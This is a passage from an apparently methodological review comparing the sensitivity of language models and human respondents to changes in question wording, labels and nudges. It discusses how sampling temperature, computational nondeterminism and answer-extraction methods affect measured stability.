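It fits less well with another of the paper's conclusions, that new labels shift people and models by comparable amounts. After subtracting noise, synonyms for the emotion labels add 0.12 for people and 0.39 for models, although the totals of 0.44 and 0.42 are similar. These subtractions are only approximate, because noise and real shifts don't simply add up in a divergence, and heavy noise can hide part of a real shift. A better method would recalculate using ten of each model's 100 answers, picked at random, so that people and models had equally small samples.

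Even with samples of equal size, the ten human answers come from ten people who may see the text differently, while the model's answers are repeated draws from a single model. People who disagree will produce more noise than a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

### Which changes people saw

Which variants are chosen also affects the result. Li and colleagues chose six of the nine variants in each task by how far they had moved the models, taking those with the most, middling and least effect from each group. They chose the other three because these notably changed the instructions people would read. Including the models' extremes is bound to make their figures vary more than people's.

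The choice of variants also raised the models' average divergence. For offensiveness, it was about 0.16 over all 42 changes but 0.26 over the nine that people saw. For emotion, it was about 0.12 over all 42 and 0.17 over the nine. The human part used fewer texts, with equal numbers for each label, which may explain some of the increase. Even so, a random choice would probably have made the models look steadier.

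People did react to some changes. Li and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. Eight of the 18 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. These included reversed labels in the offensiveness task and a typing error in the emotion task, both of which the paper's abstract describes as affecting people less than models. Telling people to be careful also shifted their emotion labels, but the same instruction hardly changed the models' labels, with an average divergence of 0.07.

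The test may overstate these effects because it treats each text as independent, even though every person labelled 20 texts under one instruction. If the people who happened to get reversed labels were a little harsher than the others, they would rate many texts as more offensive, and the difference would look like an effect of the labels. Giving each person both instructions would remove this problem, because a harsh rater would be harsh under both.

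Rating a text also differs from stating an opinion. A person who labels an email as "slightly offensive" has probably never seen it before and must work out what the label covers. Someone asked about abortion may have answered the same question many times. If labels affect familiar opinions less than they affect new judgements, people's answers would be more stable in an opinion survey than they were in this experiment.

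### Nudges in a game of choice

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) examines how a changed presentation affects decisions rather than ratings. A nudge is a feature of a choice, such as a preselected option, that steers people without taking any option away. The study used a game that Callaway and colleagues designed for people in 2023, and compared Callaway and colleagues' participants with language models playing a text version.

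A player sees a table of baskets and prizes. Each prize is worth a known number of points, but the number of each prize in a basket is hidden, and the player loses points for each number they reveal. The aim is to find a valuable basket without losing too many points. In some games, one basket is marked as the default. In others, a message suggests a basket, or the player loses fewer points for revealing the numbers for one kind of prize than for the rest.

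*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the rates for the 14 models. People took the default about 88% of the time, and several models took it 99% to 100% of the time. When the cheaper information was of little use, people still relied on it 57% of the time, compared with 83% to 100% for most models. People accepted 35% of early suggestions, and many models accepted far more. People accepted 25% of late suggestions, while some models accepted only 7% to 13%. Models that used extra computation for reasoning behaved more like people but cost an estimated 30 to 100 times as much as standard models.

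These rates alone don't measure the effect of a nudge, because some players would have picked the default without the mark. It was the basket with the most prizes, so it was often a good choice. Suppose people choose that basket in 60% of unmarked games and 88% of marked ones, while a model chooses it in 90% and 100%. The mark raises the rate by 28 percentage points for people and 10 for the model, even though the model's 100% makes it look more compliant.

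Earnings are one measure of the change. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study with eight models, reports the average points earned with and without a default.

| Player | Without default | With default | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 | 16.8 |
| o3-mini | 158.9 | 179.5 | 20.7 |
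| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146.5 | 179.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 143.0 | 179.5 | 36.6 |

The averages have margins of error of about 4 to 6 points, so GPT-4o's gain is not clearly different from people's. The two weakest models gained more than twice as much as people, mainly because they played so badly without help. Random play would have earned 150 points and perfect play about 184, so a player who accepted every default did well. In this part of the game, a model that follows the nudge more than people do also makes better decisions.

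The earlier version also ran every model at a temperature of 0.2. If the choice comes down to a single token, a model that gives "accept" a probability of 80% at temperature 1 will accept 99.9% of the time at 0.2. Some of the rates near 100% may therefore come from the low temperature and not from a stronger reaction to the nudge.

The human data in this experiment have an advantage over those in the text-label experiment. Each participant played both with and without nudges, so a researcher could estimate how far each person's choices moved. But the problems differed from game to game, so the data don't show whether a person would have chosen differently in the same game. Nudges can also carry real information. A suggestion in the game came with a free look at the best cell in the suggested basket, which a sensible player should take into account, whereas a paraphrase of an opinion question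 isn't supposed to tell the respondent anything new.

### Questions on which people disagree

A model's sensitivity also depends on how clear the task is. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no text classifications from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. The three researchers coded every text, 13 models applied the same written rules, and 165 online workers coded a selection.

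All the models except the oldest agreed with the three human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. The models also disagreed among themselves mostly where the coders did. In the seven studies with better human agreement, two models picked at random gave different labels 7.5% of the time when the coders were unanimous and 25% when the coders were split. The pattern was similar in the other seven studies. When Nakamura and colleagues made small changes to the prompts, most models changed their labels significantly more on the texts that divided the coders.

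A study's choice of texts can therefore make the same models look more or less stable. With the rates above, disagreement between models would average 11% if a fifth of the texts were contested and 18% if three-fifths were. The choice should affect people too, so a comparison is fair only if people and models label the same texts. Reporting clear and contested texts separately also helps, because a model that is unstable only where people are divided has a different weakness from one that is unstable on both kinds of text.

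The coders did not get the small prompt changes, so nobody knows whether their labels would also have shifted more on the contested texts. People and models did both get one change, a clearer set of rules that Nakamura and colleagues wrote for a study of how advisers discuss an adversary's domestic politics. Everyone then coded the texts again. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between people and most of the recent models also rose, but two small models did worse with the longer rules. These results show that vague instructions cause disagreement in both people and models. They don't measure sensitivity to wording, since the new rules were meant to change how everyone coded.

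The link between disagreement and instability may not hold for opinions. Coders disagree about a text when its meaning is unclear, and each could easily have chosen differently. But the public disagrees about abortion even though many people on both sides are certain of their view, so a question can divide a population while each person's answer stays the same under any reasonable wording. The Carnegie Mellon team cite evidence that people who are more confident in an opinion are less affected by changes to the question. They measured confidence in their nine models by how concentrated each model's answers were, and found no consistent relationship of this kind. To test the link between disagreement and instability properly, a study would have to record how sure each person is as well as how the group divides.

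### The comparison nobody has made

The five studies differ mainly in what people did.

| Study | What people answered | Did one person see both versions? | Opinion questions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* | None of the changed questions | No | Yes |
| Rupprecht and colleagues | None of the changed questions | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Nine changed instructions per task | No | No, text ratings |
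| Cherep and colleagues | Games with and without nudges | Yes, but in different games | No, choices in a game |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Original and clearer coding rules | Yes, three coders | No, text classification |

Together, these studies make it hard to argue that only machines are sensitive to presentation. People accepted defaults, and their labels shifted when the set of labels changed. The argument that models lack opinions requires models to be more sensitive than people, and the studies suggest that some models are, to details such as the order of the labels. The direct evidence comes from two labelling tasks, with human groups of ten and open models from 2023 and 2024. Stronger models may behave differently. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was the steadiest of the five models in the labelling experiment, and large models were also the steadiest on the World Values Survey, but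 the Carnegie Mellon team saw no consistent effect of size in Llama 2.

None of the five experiments asked the same people several wordings of an opinion question and also tested a model. Moore and colleagues came closest, with 81 people who answered paraphrases, but they didn't repeat questions in the same wording, so their data can't be used to calculate people's excess disagreement and compare it with the model's.

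Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Li and colleagues spent £2,400 on their whole human study, paying participants £9 an hour and the website a fee of a third of that. At those rates, an eight-minute questionnaire costs £1.60 per person, so 300 people could answer a set of questions, a reworded version and the original set again, on three different days, for about £1,440.

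## Setting sampling temperature against human trial-to-trial noise

The experiments described so far ran models at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, or at the provider's default. None of these settings has an established counterpart in people. But the choice of temperature largely determines how often a model repeats its answers, and it changes how strongly rewording a question seems to affect them.

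### How temperature sets the retest figure

Before the software draws a token, the model computes a score z, called a logit, for each candidate. The software then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which divides every score by the temperature T:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over all the candidates, so the probabilities add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the software draws from the model's own probabilities. Sun and Zhang (2025) call this unbiased sampling in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between scores, and higher ones narrow them. At 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the most likely token.

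When a model answers a yes-or-no question in one token, the odds of "yes" at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose a model says "yes" 70% of the time at temperature 1, which is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 5.44, so the model says "yes" 84% of the time. Two independent draws agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability of "yes".

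| Temperature | Probability of "yes" | Agreement between two draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.52 |

The model's scores are the same in every row. If people repeat their answers to this question 75% of the time, a researcher can make the model less stable than people by choosing a temperature of 1, more stable by choosing 0.2, or equally stable by choosing 0.48. A retest figure for a model therefore means little unless the study reports and justifies the temperature.

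### What remains after subtracting the noise

Excess disagreement is meant to separate the effect of a rewording from this noise. Suppose a respondent says "yes" with probability p_A to one wording and p_B to the other, and all the draws are independent. The answers to the two wordings differ with probability:

p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A)

When a researcher repeats one wording, the two answers differ with probability 2p_A(1 − p_A) for wording A and 2p_B(1 − p_B) for wording B. The average of these is:

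p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)

Subtracting the average from the cross-wording figure leaves p_A² + p_B² − 2p_A p_B, so:

excess disagreement = (p_A − p_B)²

For a yes-or-no question, excess disagreement is thus the squared shift in the probability of "yes", (p_A − p_B)². Subtraction removes the noise but not the effect of temperature, because temperature changes p_A and p_B themselves.

Suppose a model sampled at temperature 1 says "yes" 55% of the time to one wording of a question and 45% of the time to another. Its answers differ 50.5% of the time across wordings and 49.5% of the time within one, so rewording adds only 0.01 to the disagreement rate. At temperature 0, the same model always says "yes" to the first wording and "no" to the second. Its retest disagreement is then 0 and its cross-wording disagreement is 1, so the measured effect of rewording rises from 0.01 to 1 because of the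 temperature setting alone.

Sampling at temperature 0 can also hide a large effect. The next table adds a question on which the rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 55%. Both pairs of percentages are for the model at temperature 1, and the table's entries are excess disagreement.

| Temperature | From 55% to 45% | From 95% to 55% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
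| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.08 |

At temperature 0, a model always picks its most likely option, so in a choice between two options, a shift in probability changes the model's choice only if it crosses 50%. Sun and Zhang illustrate this with a price cut on Pampers diapers. If the cut raises a model's probability of choosing Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51, its choice changes. If it raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.49, the choice stays the same, although the price had a far larger effect.

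These errors don't cancel out over a long questionnaire. Suppose every rewording lowers the probability of "yes" by 10 points, and the starting probabilities are spread evenly from 10% to 100%. At temperature 0, about 11% of the answers flip between wordings and none change when the same wording is repeated, so the excess over retest noise is 0.11. At temperature 1, about 37% of the answers differ between wordings and 36% differ when the same wording is repeated, so the excess is 0.01. The model therefore looks steadier at temperature 0 if we count raw flips, but eleven times as sensitive to wording as at temperature 1 if we subtract the retest noise.

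The identity also applies to a group of people, where excess disagreement is the average of each person's squared shift. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 30% gave different answers to two wordings, and 25% would have changed their answer if asked the same wording twice. The excess of 0.05 corresponds to a typical shift of √0.05, or about 22 percentage points, in a person's chance of saying "yes", even though the group's total did not change. This assumes that people answer independently each time, so remembering an earlier answer would distort the figure.

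Comparing a model at temperature 0 with people's ordinary answers removes the noise from the model's answers but not from theirs. If every person's probability of giving an answer shifted from 55% to 45% between two versions of a question, their excess would be 0.01, while a model with the same probabilities would score 1 at temperature 0. To treat both alike, the researcher would have to ask each person each version many times and keep the most common answer, which is rarely practical.

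### What human noise looks like

Panel surveys estimate how much noise there is in people's answers, but experiments on repeated choices show more about its form. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (1994), John Hey and Chris Orme gave 80 people the same 100 choices between pairs of gambles on two occasions, and people changed about a quarter of their answers. A choice between gambles is not an opinion, so this figure shouldn't serve as a baseline for survey questions, but it does show that people are inconsistent even when the question is clear and unchanged.

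Economists describe this behaviour with random-utility models. In these models, each option has a steady value for the person plus a random error that varies between occasions, and the person picks the option with the highest total. A small error can reverse the choice between options of similar value, but if one option is much better, reversing the choice takes a large error, which is rare.

Sun and Zhang use a standard model of this kind, the multinomial logit, in which the errors follow the type I extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve. The resulting choice probabilities have the same form as the softmax formula. If the software multiplied random errors from this distribution by T, added them to the logits and took the highest total, it would choose each token with the same probability as it does when sampling at temperature T. A language model at temperature T is therefore mathematically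 a random-utility chooser, with T as the size of its noise.

This makes sampling a reasonable first model of a wavering person, but it gives no reason to think that a temperature of 1 produces a human amount of noise. It also doesn't settle whether the probabilities represent one person's wavering or a divided public. Sun and Zhang suggest reading a model's probability of choosing Pampers as its estimate of the brand's market share. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) also distinguishes temperature sampling from disagreement between people. People disagree about the emotion in a text because they perceive it differently or come from different cultures, whereas temperature only spreads or concentrates one model's probabilities.

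Human noise also differs from sampling in how far answers move on a retest. On an ordered scale, a person who wavers will mostly move to a neighbouring option, whereas raising the temperature makes every unlikely option more probable, including those at the far end. Suppose a model's probabilities from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" are 1%, 4%, 15%, 60% and 20%. At temperature 2 they become about 5%, 10%, 20%, 41% and 23%. Retest disagreement rises from 58% to 73%, but the chance that two answers fall on opposite sides of the midpoint more than doubles, from 8% to 20%. A model tuned to match how often people change their answer could therefore reverse its position far more often than they do. This may have contributed to the frequent midpoint crossings in *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, which raised the temperature as one way of adding variety.

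People also make slips that have nothing to do with how close the options are. If a woman who is certain of her view ticks the wrong box 2% of the time, her answers to the same question on two occasions will differ about 4% of the time. An equally certain model will almost never change its answer at ordinary temperatures. A person's errors can also persist through a whole sitting, since someone in a bad mood may rate everything more harshly that day. A model's errors in separate conversations are independent, so they cancel out better when averaged over many questions. Even if the person and the model changed their answers to single questions equally often, the model's total score would be steadier.

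### How much variety temperature adds

Raising the temperature often has very little effect, because many models put nearly all their probability on one option. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, studied sentences about what people can do, such as "Mike can bake a cake", with "even" or "only" added. In four separate surveys, each with a different layout of a five-point scale, 108 people rated the ability of the person described. Llama 3.3 70B rated the same 60 sentences in all four layouts, 20 times each at temperature 1.

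The model gave every sentence with "only" the top rating of 5 in every layout and on every run, for 2,400 identical answers. People's ratings averaged 4.31. For sentences with "even", the model averaged 1.41 and people averaged 2.07. Brousse and Radpour then varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences, and the answers hardly changed, because temperature has little effect when one option is almost certain. With two options, one that has a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1 still has a probability of 97% at temperature 2.

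In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) found the same contrast in word association, where people say the first word that a cue brings to mind. They asked three models for associations with 490 cue words, 100 times per cue, at temperatures of 0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2. For "beach", about 100 people produced 30 different first words. At temperature 1, the small Mistral model produced 17, Llama produced 4, and the larger Qwen model gave "sand" every time. Higher temperatures made the models' answers more varied but also less typical of what people say. A temperature that matches the number of different answers people give may therefore not produce the same answers.

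Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *CogGym*. They converted 258 published psychology experiments into a common format and ran them on 50 models. Many of the experiments use questions with no correct answer, such as who is to blame for an accident. For some of the models, they compared the spread of repeated answers at temperature 1 with the spread across human participants. The models' spread was 72% of the human spread for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus.

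This doesn't mean all four models are steadier than a person, because the human figure is a spread between people, like the norms in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' study. Multiplying it by √(1 − reliability) gives the spread within one person. If a question's reliability is 0.67, as in the earlier example of a human baseline, one person's answers have 57% of the spread across people. If the percentages in *CogGym* are ratios of standard deviations, GPT-5.2 would be noisier than a person and the other three steadier. If they are ratios of variances, the figure for one person is 33%, and Gemini would also be slightly noisier. Wu and colleagues had no repeated human answers to settle which models are noisier than a person.

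Other studies have found that a higher temperature can bring models closer to people. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models repeated experiments on business decisions. Their answers clustered on a few options while people's varied widely, and in one experiment a higher temperature narrowed the gap by spreading the models' answers out. The comparison kept only successfully generated answers, so it would not show whether the higher temperature also produced more unusable ones. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) measured how widely responses ranged in meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to people at temperatures of 0.75 and 0.90, but GPT-4o's answers stayed too narrow at every temperature, so a setting that brings one model close to people can leave another with too little variety.

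Describing a different person in each prompt is a better way to reproduce differences between people. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, measured the variety of answers with entropy, which on a five-option question ranges from 0 bits if everyone gives the same answer to 2.32 bits if all options are equally common. On a short questionnaire about wanting the best of everything, real people's answers scored 2.20 bits and those of Llama 3.1 without a persona scored 1.24. When each prompt included one real person's answers to a personality questionnaire, the model's score rose to 2.01 at the same temperature.

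Raising the temperature did not have a comparable effect, and it made another part of the simulation less accurate. Lee and Wang checked how well simulated people reproduced the correlations between different questionnaires in a human panel. With Llama, the average error in a correlation rose from 0.25 at the default temperature to 0.36 when they raised the temperature by 0.4. The error also grew in the other two models. If a study uses personas, they should supply the differences between respondents, leaving temperature to supply the noise in each respondent's answers.

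Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that a simulation could draw a person's general features with a lot of variety and the more specific features with less, so that each simulated person remains coherent.

### Choosing a setting

Temperature 0 suits a researcher who needs a reproducible score, but for the reasons above it is a poor choice for measuring sensitivity to wording. A temperature of 1 arguably represents the model better, because the software then samples from the probabilities the model computes. Anthis and colleagues note that it is also the default in most programming interfaces. They report an objection from earlier work that temperature isn't "meaningful" for comparisons with people, since sampling at 1 only reflects the model's confidence in its answer. They accept that a model's scores don't directly represent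 human diversity, but still recommend testing several temperatures.

No temperature inherently matches human trial-to-trial noise, but a study that samples answers has to choose one, and it can at least show how much its conclusion depends on that choice. If a model looks less stable than people at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the choice of temperature probably isn't responsible. If the result reverses between 0.5 and 1, the study has not established whether the model or people are more stable.

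The product's default temperature is the right setting for the claim about what a user will see tomorrow. Defaults are less suitable for comparing models with each other, because they can differ. The three models in Lee and Wang's study had documented defaults of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8. A model that says "yes" 70% of the time at temperature 1.0 gives the same answer twice 58% of the time at that setting and 62% of the time at 0.8, so two models with identical scores before temperature is applied would appear to differ in stability.

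A researcher can also tune the temperature until the model's answers are as spread out as people's. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) did this in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* for judgements about whether someone had broken a rule. In one of their stories, a restaurant bans dogs to keep out unruly pets, and a blind man comes in with a guide dog. People rated how far they agreed that he broke the rule. Nunes and colleagues point out that researchers who use a temperature of 0, the default or an arbitrary value can't tell whether a model's answers vary little because of the model or because of the setting.

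They calculated the standard deviation of people's ratings for each of 16 stories. They then had each model rate the stories ten times at each of ten temperatures, and kept the temperature at which its standard deviations came closest to people's. The best match was 0.4 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.9 for Gemini Pro, 1.0 for Llama 3.2 90B and 1.8 for GPT-4o. In the main experiment, the models' standard deviations still averaged only 0.57 to 0.70, compared with 1.16 for people. The difference was statistically significant for Claude and GPT-4o.

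The low setting for Claude is odd, because if its answers were too uniform at 0.4, a higher temperature should normally have brought them closer to people's. With only ten ratings for each story and temperature, chance may have affected the choice. The high setting for GPT-4o may have contributed to its invalid answers. Nunes and colleagues had to discard over a quarter of them, mostly for failing an attention check.

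The main problem for a study of stability is that the target, 1.16, is again the spread across people, each of whom rated a story once. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.67, one person's repeated ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.67. The models at 0.57 to 0.70 would then be about as noisy as a person, and raising their spread to 1.16 would have made them much noisier. That target makes sense only if each run is meant to stand for a different person. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses a target of this kind, fitting a separate temperature for each model and group of test questions to bring the model's probabilities as close as possible to the distribution of students' answers.

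Tuning the temperature to people's own retest disagreement would be a better match, but it fixes the retest result in advance. Researchers who tune a model until it changes 25% of its answers on a retest, as people do, can't then use that rate as evidence that models and people are equally stable. They can still test whether rewording a question affects the model more than it affects people, but they should choose the temperature on one set of questions and measure the effect of rewording on another.

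One temperature may not fit every question, though. Suppose people change their answers 25% of the time on each of two questions, while a model's probability of "yes" at temperature 1 is 70% on the first and 99.9% on the second. Matching the human rate on the first question requires a temperature of 0.48, at which the model almost never changes its answer to the second. Matching it on the second requires a temperature of 3.9, at which the model's answers to the first are close to a coin toss. At some temperature in between, the model's average rate over both questions could match the human average even though its rate on each question does not.

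If the provider shares token probabilities, the researcher doesn't need to sample answers. For a one-token answer, a single call gives p, and the formulas above give the retest and cross-wording disagreement at any temperature. This also avoids the mismatch in Moore and colleagues' study, which compared a model's probabilities with people's single choices. Here the researcher uses the probabilities only to calculate how often single choices would differ, which is what researchers observe in people.

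Reading a model's probabilities instead of sampling its choices can save a lot of computation. Sun and Zhang had GPT-4o choose between two brands of diapers or neither, 1,000 times at each of 16 prices. Averaged over the prices, the variance was 0.1109 for its choices and 0.0046 for its probability of choosing Pampers. Reaching the same precision would take about 24 times as many choices as probabilities.

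Not every provider makes token probabilities available, and Nunes and colleagues note that some return unreliable ones. The first token's probability may also not match the answer the model would have written out. Anthis and colleagues cite a test of three methods for reproducing how a human population answers, in which token probabilities did worst and asking the model to state the percentages did best. Wu and colleagues also found that stated percentages came closer to people's answers than repeated sampling did. However, stated percentages don't measure stability, because they are forecasts of how other people will answer and don't show how much the model's own answers vary.

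### Differing answers at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the randomness. Computers round numbers at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Rounding alone would not make answers vary if the computer always added the numbers in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an explanation from He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The same batch would give the same result every time, but a user cannot control who else is sending requests. The differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change the chosen token when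 the two highest scores are close.

Requests sent one at a time can vary as well. Servers often save the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the same beginning appears again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies the differences this reuse can cause when every request is sent alone. Survey prompts often start with the same long instructions for every question, so a server might reuse the computation for those instructions.

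*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same tests varied by ten percentage points or more between runs at temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities and found that models are less sensitive to it when they give short answers or when their probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

A one-letter answer to an opinion question is therefore fairly safe from rounding errors unless the model is almost evenly split. Suppose rounding changes the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores by 0.02. At temperature 1, this moves the probability of "yes" by at most half a percentage point, which is too small for a survey to detect. At temperature 0, it can reverse the answer if the probability was between 49.5% and 50.5%. Researchers who ask each wording once would attribute the reversal to the wording, so they should repeat the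 identical prompt even at temperature 0, preferably at different times of day and mixed in with other questions.

Fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws, doesn't solve this problem. *The Token Not Taken* explains that a seed controls the sampling but not the arithmetic. Using the same seed for every call can also distort a comparison of wordings. Suppose the software answers "yes" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below p, and p is 0.55 for one wording and 0.45 for the other. With a shared seed, the two answers differ only when the number falls between 0.45 and 0.55, which happens 10% of the time. Retest disagreement is 0, so the excess is 0.10. Independent draws gave 0.01 and temperature 0 gave 1, so the same model gets three different scores for one rewording. A shared seed is useful for debugging, but the formula for excess disagreement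 requires independent draws.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and the software samples every token of it. A small early difference can lead the model to a different argument and so to a different answer. Sun and Zhang observed a mild version of this in their diaper study, where GPT-4o wrote about five tokens on average before naming a brand. Because temperature affects the earlier words, it can change the probabilities when the model chooses, even though the formula doesn't change the underlying scores for a given text.

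Suppose 70% of a model's chains of reasoning favour a policy, after which it says "yes" with 99% probability. The other 30% oppose the policy, after which it says "yes" with 1% probability. Over many complete runs, the model says "yes" about 70% of the time, and two runs agree 58% of the time. A researcher who calculates agreement from the 99% probability at the end of a single favourable run gets 98%, because that probability leaves out the variation between chains of reasoning, which causes most of the noise.

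Averaging the final probabilities over many runs correctly estimates how often the model says "yes", but it takes only about 5% fewer runs than counting the choices, because the variance of the final probabilities (0.202) is close to the variance of the choices (0.212). In the diaper study, reading probabilities reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 24. For a model that reasons, the researcher has to repeat the whole process, with the same amount of reasoning each time.

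The researcher may not be able to choose the temperature either. GPT-5 mini accepts only the default value of 1, according to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. Some models accept a temperature only when their reasoning is switched off. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the setting and that any value sent is ignored. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* gives the same warning for that model. An ignored value is more dangerous than an error message because a researcher could request temperature 0, receive ordinary sampled answers and report the resulting noise as instability at temperature 0.

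When a model's temperature is fixed, a researcher can still reduce the noise by running each question several times and taking the majority answer. If the model says "yes" 70% of the time, the majority of five runs is "yes" 84% of the time, and two such majorities agree 73% of the time. Taking the majority of five runs has almost the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.5, and it resembles a person in Zaller and Feldman's theory thinking of five considerations before answering. There is no equally simple way to add noise, so if the model is steadier than people on a retest, the study should report both figures without adjusting for the difference.

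## Recording answers, refusals and exclusions

A person taking a survey ticks a box, but a language model writes text, which the researcher has to match to one of the options. The reply might be "B", "Sure! I'd go with B", or three paragraphs on both sides of the issue. If the researcher misreads replies, the model can appear to change its answer when it didn't. Discarding replies that are hard to classify can also hide real changes.

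### The first token and the written answer

The method that takes the least compute records whichever option letter ("A", "B", "C" and so on) is most likely to be the model's first token, and ignores the written reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared this letter with the written reply. They gave six models 414 OpinionQA questions, each with its options in ten different orders, and trained a classifier to sort the written replies. For the smallest Llama 2, the two methods disagreed up to 66.2% of the time, partly because the model refused many questions in writing. For the largest Llama 2, the rate was as low as 13.3%.

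The choice of method also changed how stable the models looked. With the loosest instructions, the entropy of the smallest Llama 2's answers over the ten orders was 1.19 by first token and 0.41 in writing. An entropy of 0 means the same answer every time. Mistral's Mixtral looked less stable in writing, with 0.52 by first token and 0.68 in writing. The 0.41 may overstate Llama's stability, because refusing in all ten orders also scores 0, and this model refused up to 51.4% of the time. If it had refused the same half of the questions in all ten orders, its entropy on the other half would have averaged 0.82.

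Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found a similar pattern on MMLU, a knowledge test. Gemma 7B often began its reply with "Answer:" instead of a letter, and the answer read from its first token disagreed with its written answer 56.8% of the time. When the options changed position, the entropy of its answers was 0.87 measured by first token and 0.56 measured by written answer. For Mistral 7B, which usually started with the letter, both methods gave 0.52.

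These models are old, but Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, found large differences in newer ones. They compared eight ways of getting answers from ten open-weight models prompted with personas, producing 32 million simulated responses. To test robustness, they gave the options as words or as letters, in the original or reversed order. The table shows how well a persona's answers agreed across these four versions, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

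| Method | Models with 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, valid options only | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| One valid option in a fixed format | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the model then classifies | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Switching from first-token probabilities to classified free text raises agreement from 0.27 to 0.76 among the largest models, but first-token probabilities do best among the smallest. The averages leave out any run with more than 10% invalid answers, so the methods may have been tested on different runs. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate surveys. A researcher who still wants to use them to calculate disagreement should first check on a sample of questions that they match the model's written answers.

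### Forced choice and free text

Letting a model write freely can also change the position it takes. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, which has four answer options and no neutral one. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave language models this questionnaire pressed them to choose an option. Without that pressure, four of the ten models never chose one, and the model that chose most often did so for 75.8% of the statements. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 of the replies that chose no option. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides.

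Röttger and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B with ten wordings of the instruction in each format. In multiple choice, the model had to pick an option. In free text, it had to take a clear stance in a piece of writing such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing. Both models also contradicted themselves across the ten wordings on fewer statements in free text. GPT-3.5 did so on 13 statements, compared with 23 in multiple choice, and Mistral on 10, compared with 14. But as Röttger and colleagues point out, a model that disagrees with nearly everything has few chances to contradict itself.

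They also write that instability is "clearly much more extreme" in models than in people, although no people took their test. They count a contradiction if even one of the ten answers to a statement differs in direction from the rest. A person who gave her usual answer 95% of the time would contradict herself on about 40% of the statements, slightly more than GPT-3.5's 37% in multiple choice. The models ran at temperature 0, so random variation would have caused almost none of their contradictions. People would need a retest before anyone could say whether they or the models are more sensitive to wording.

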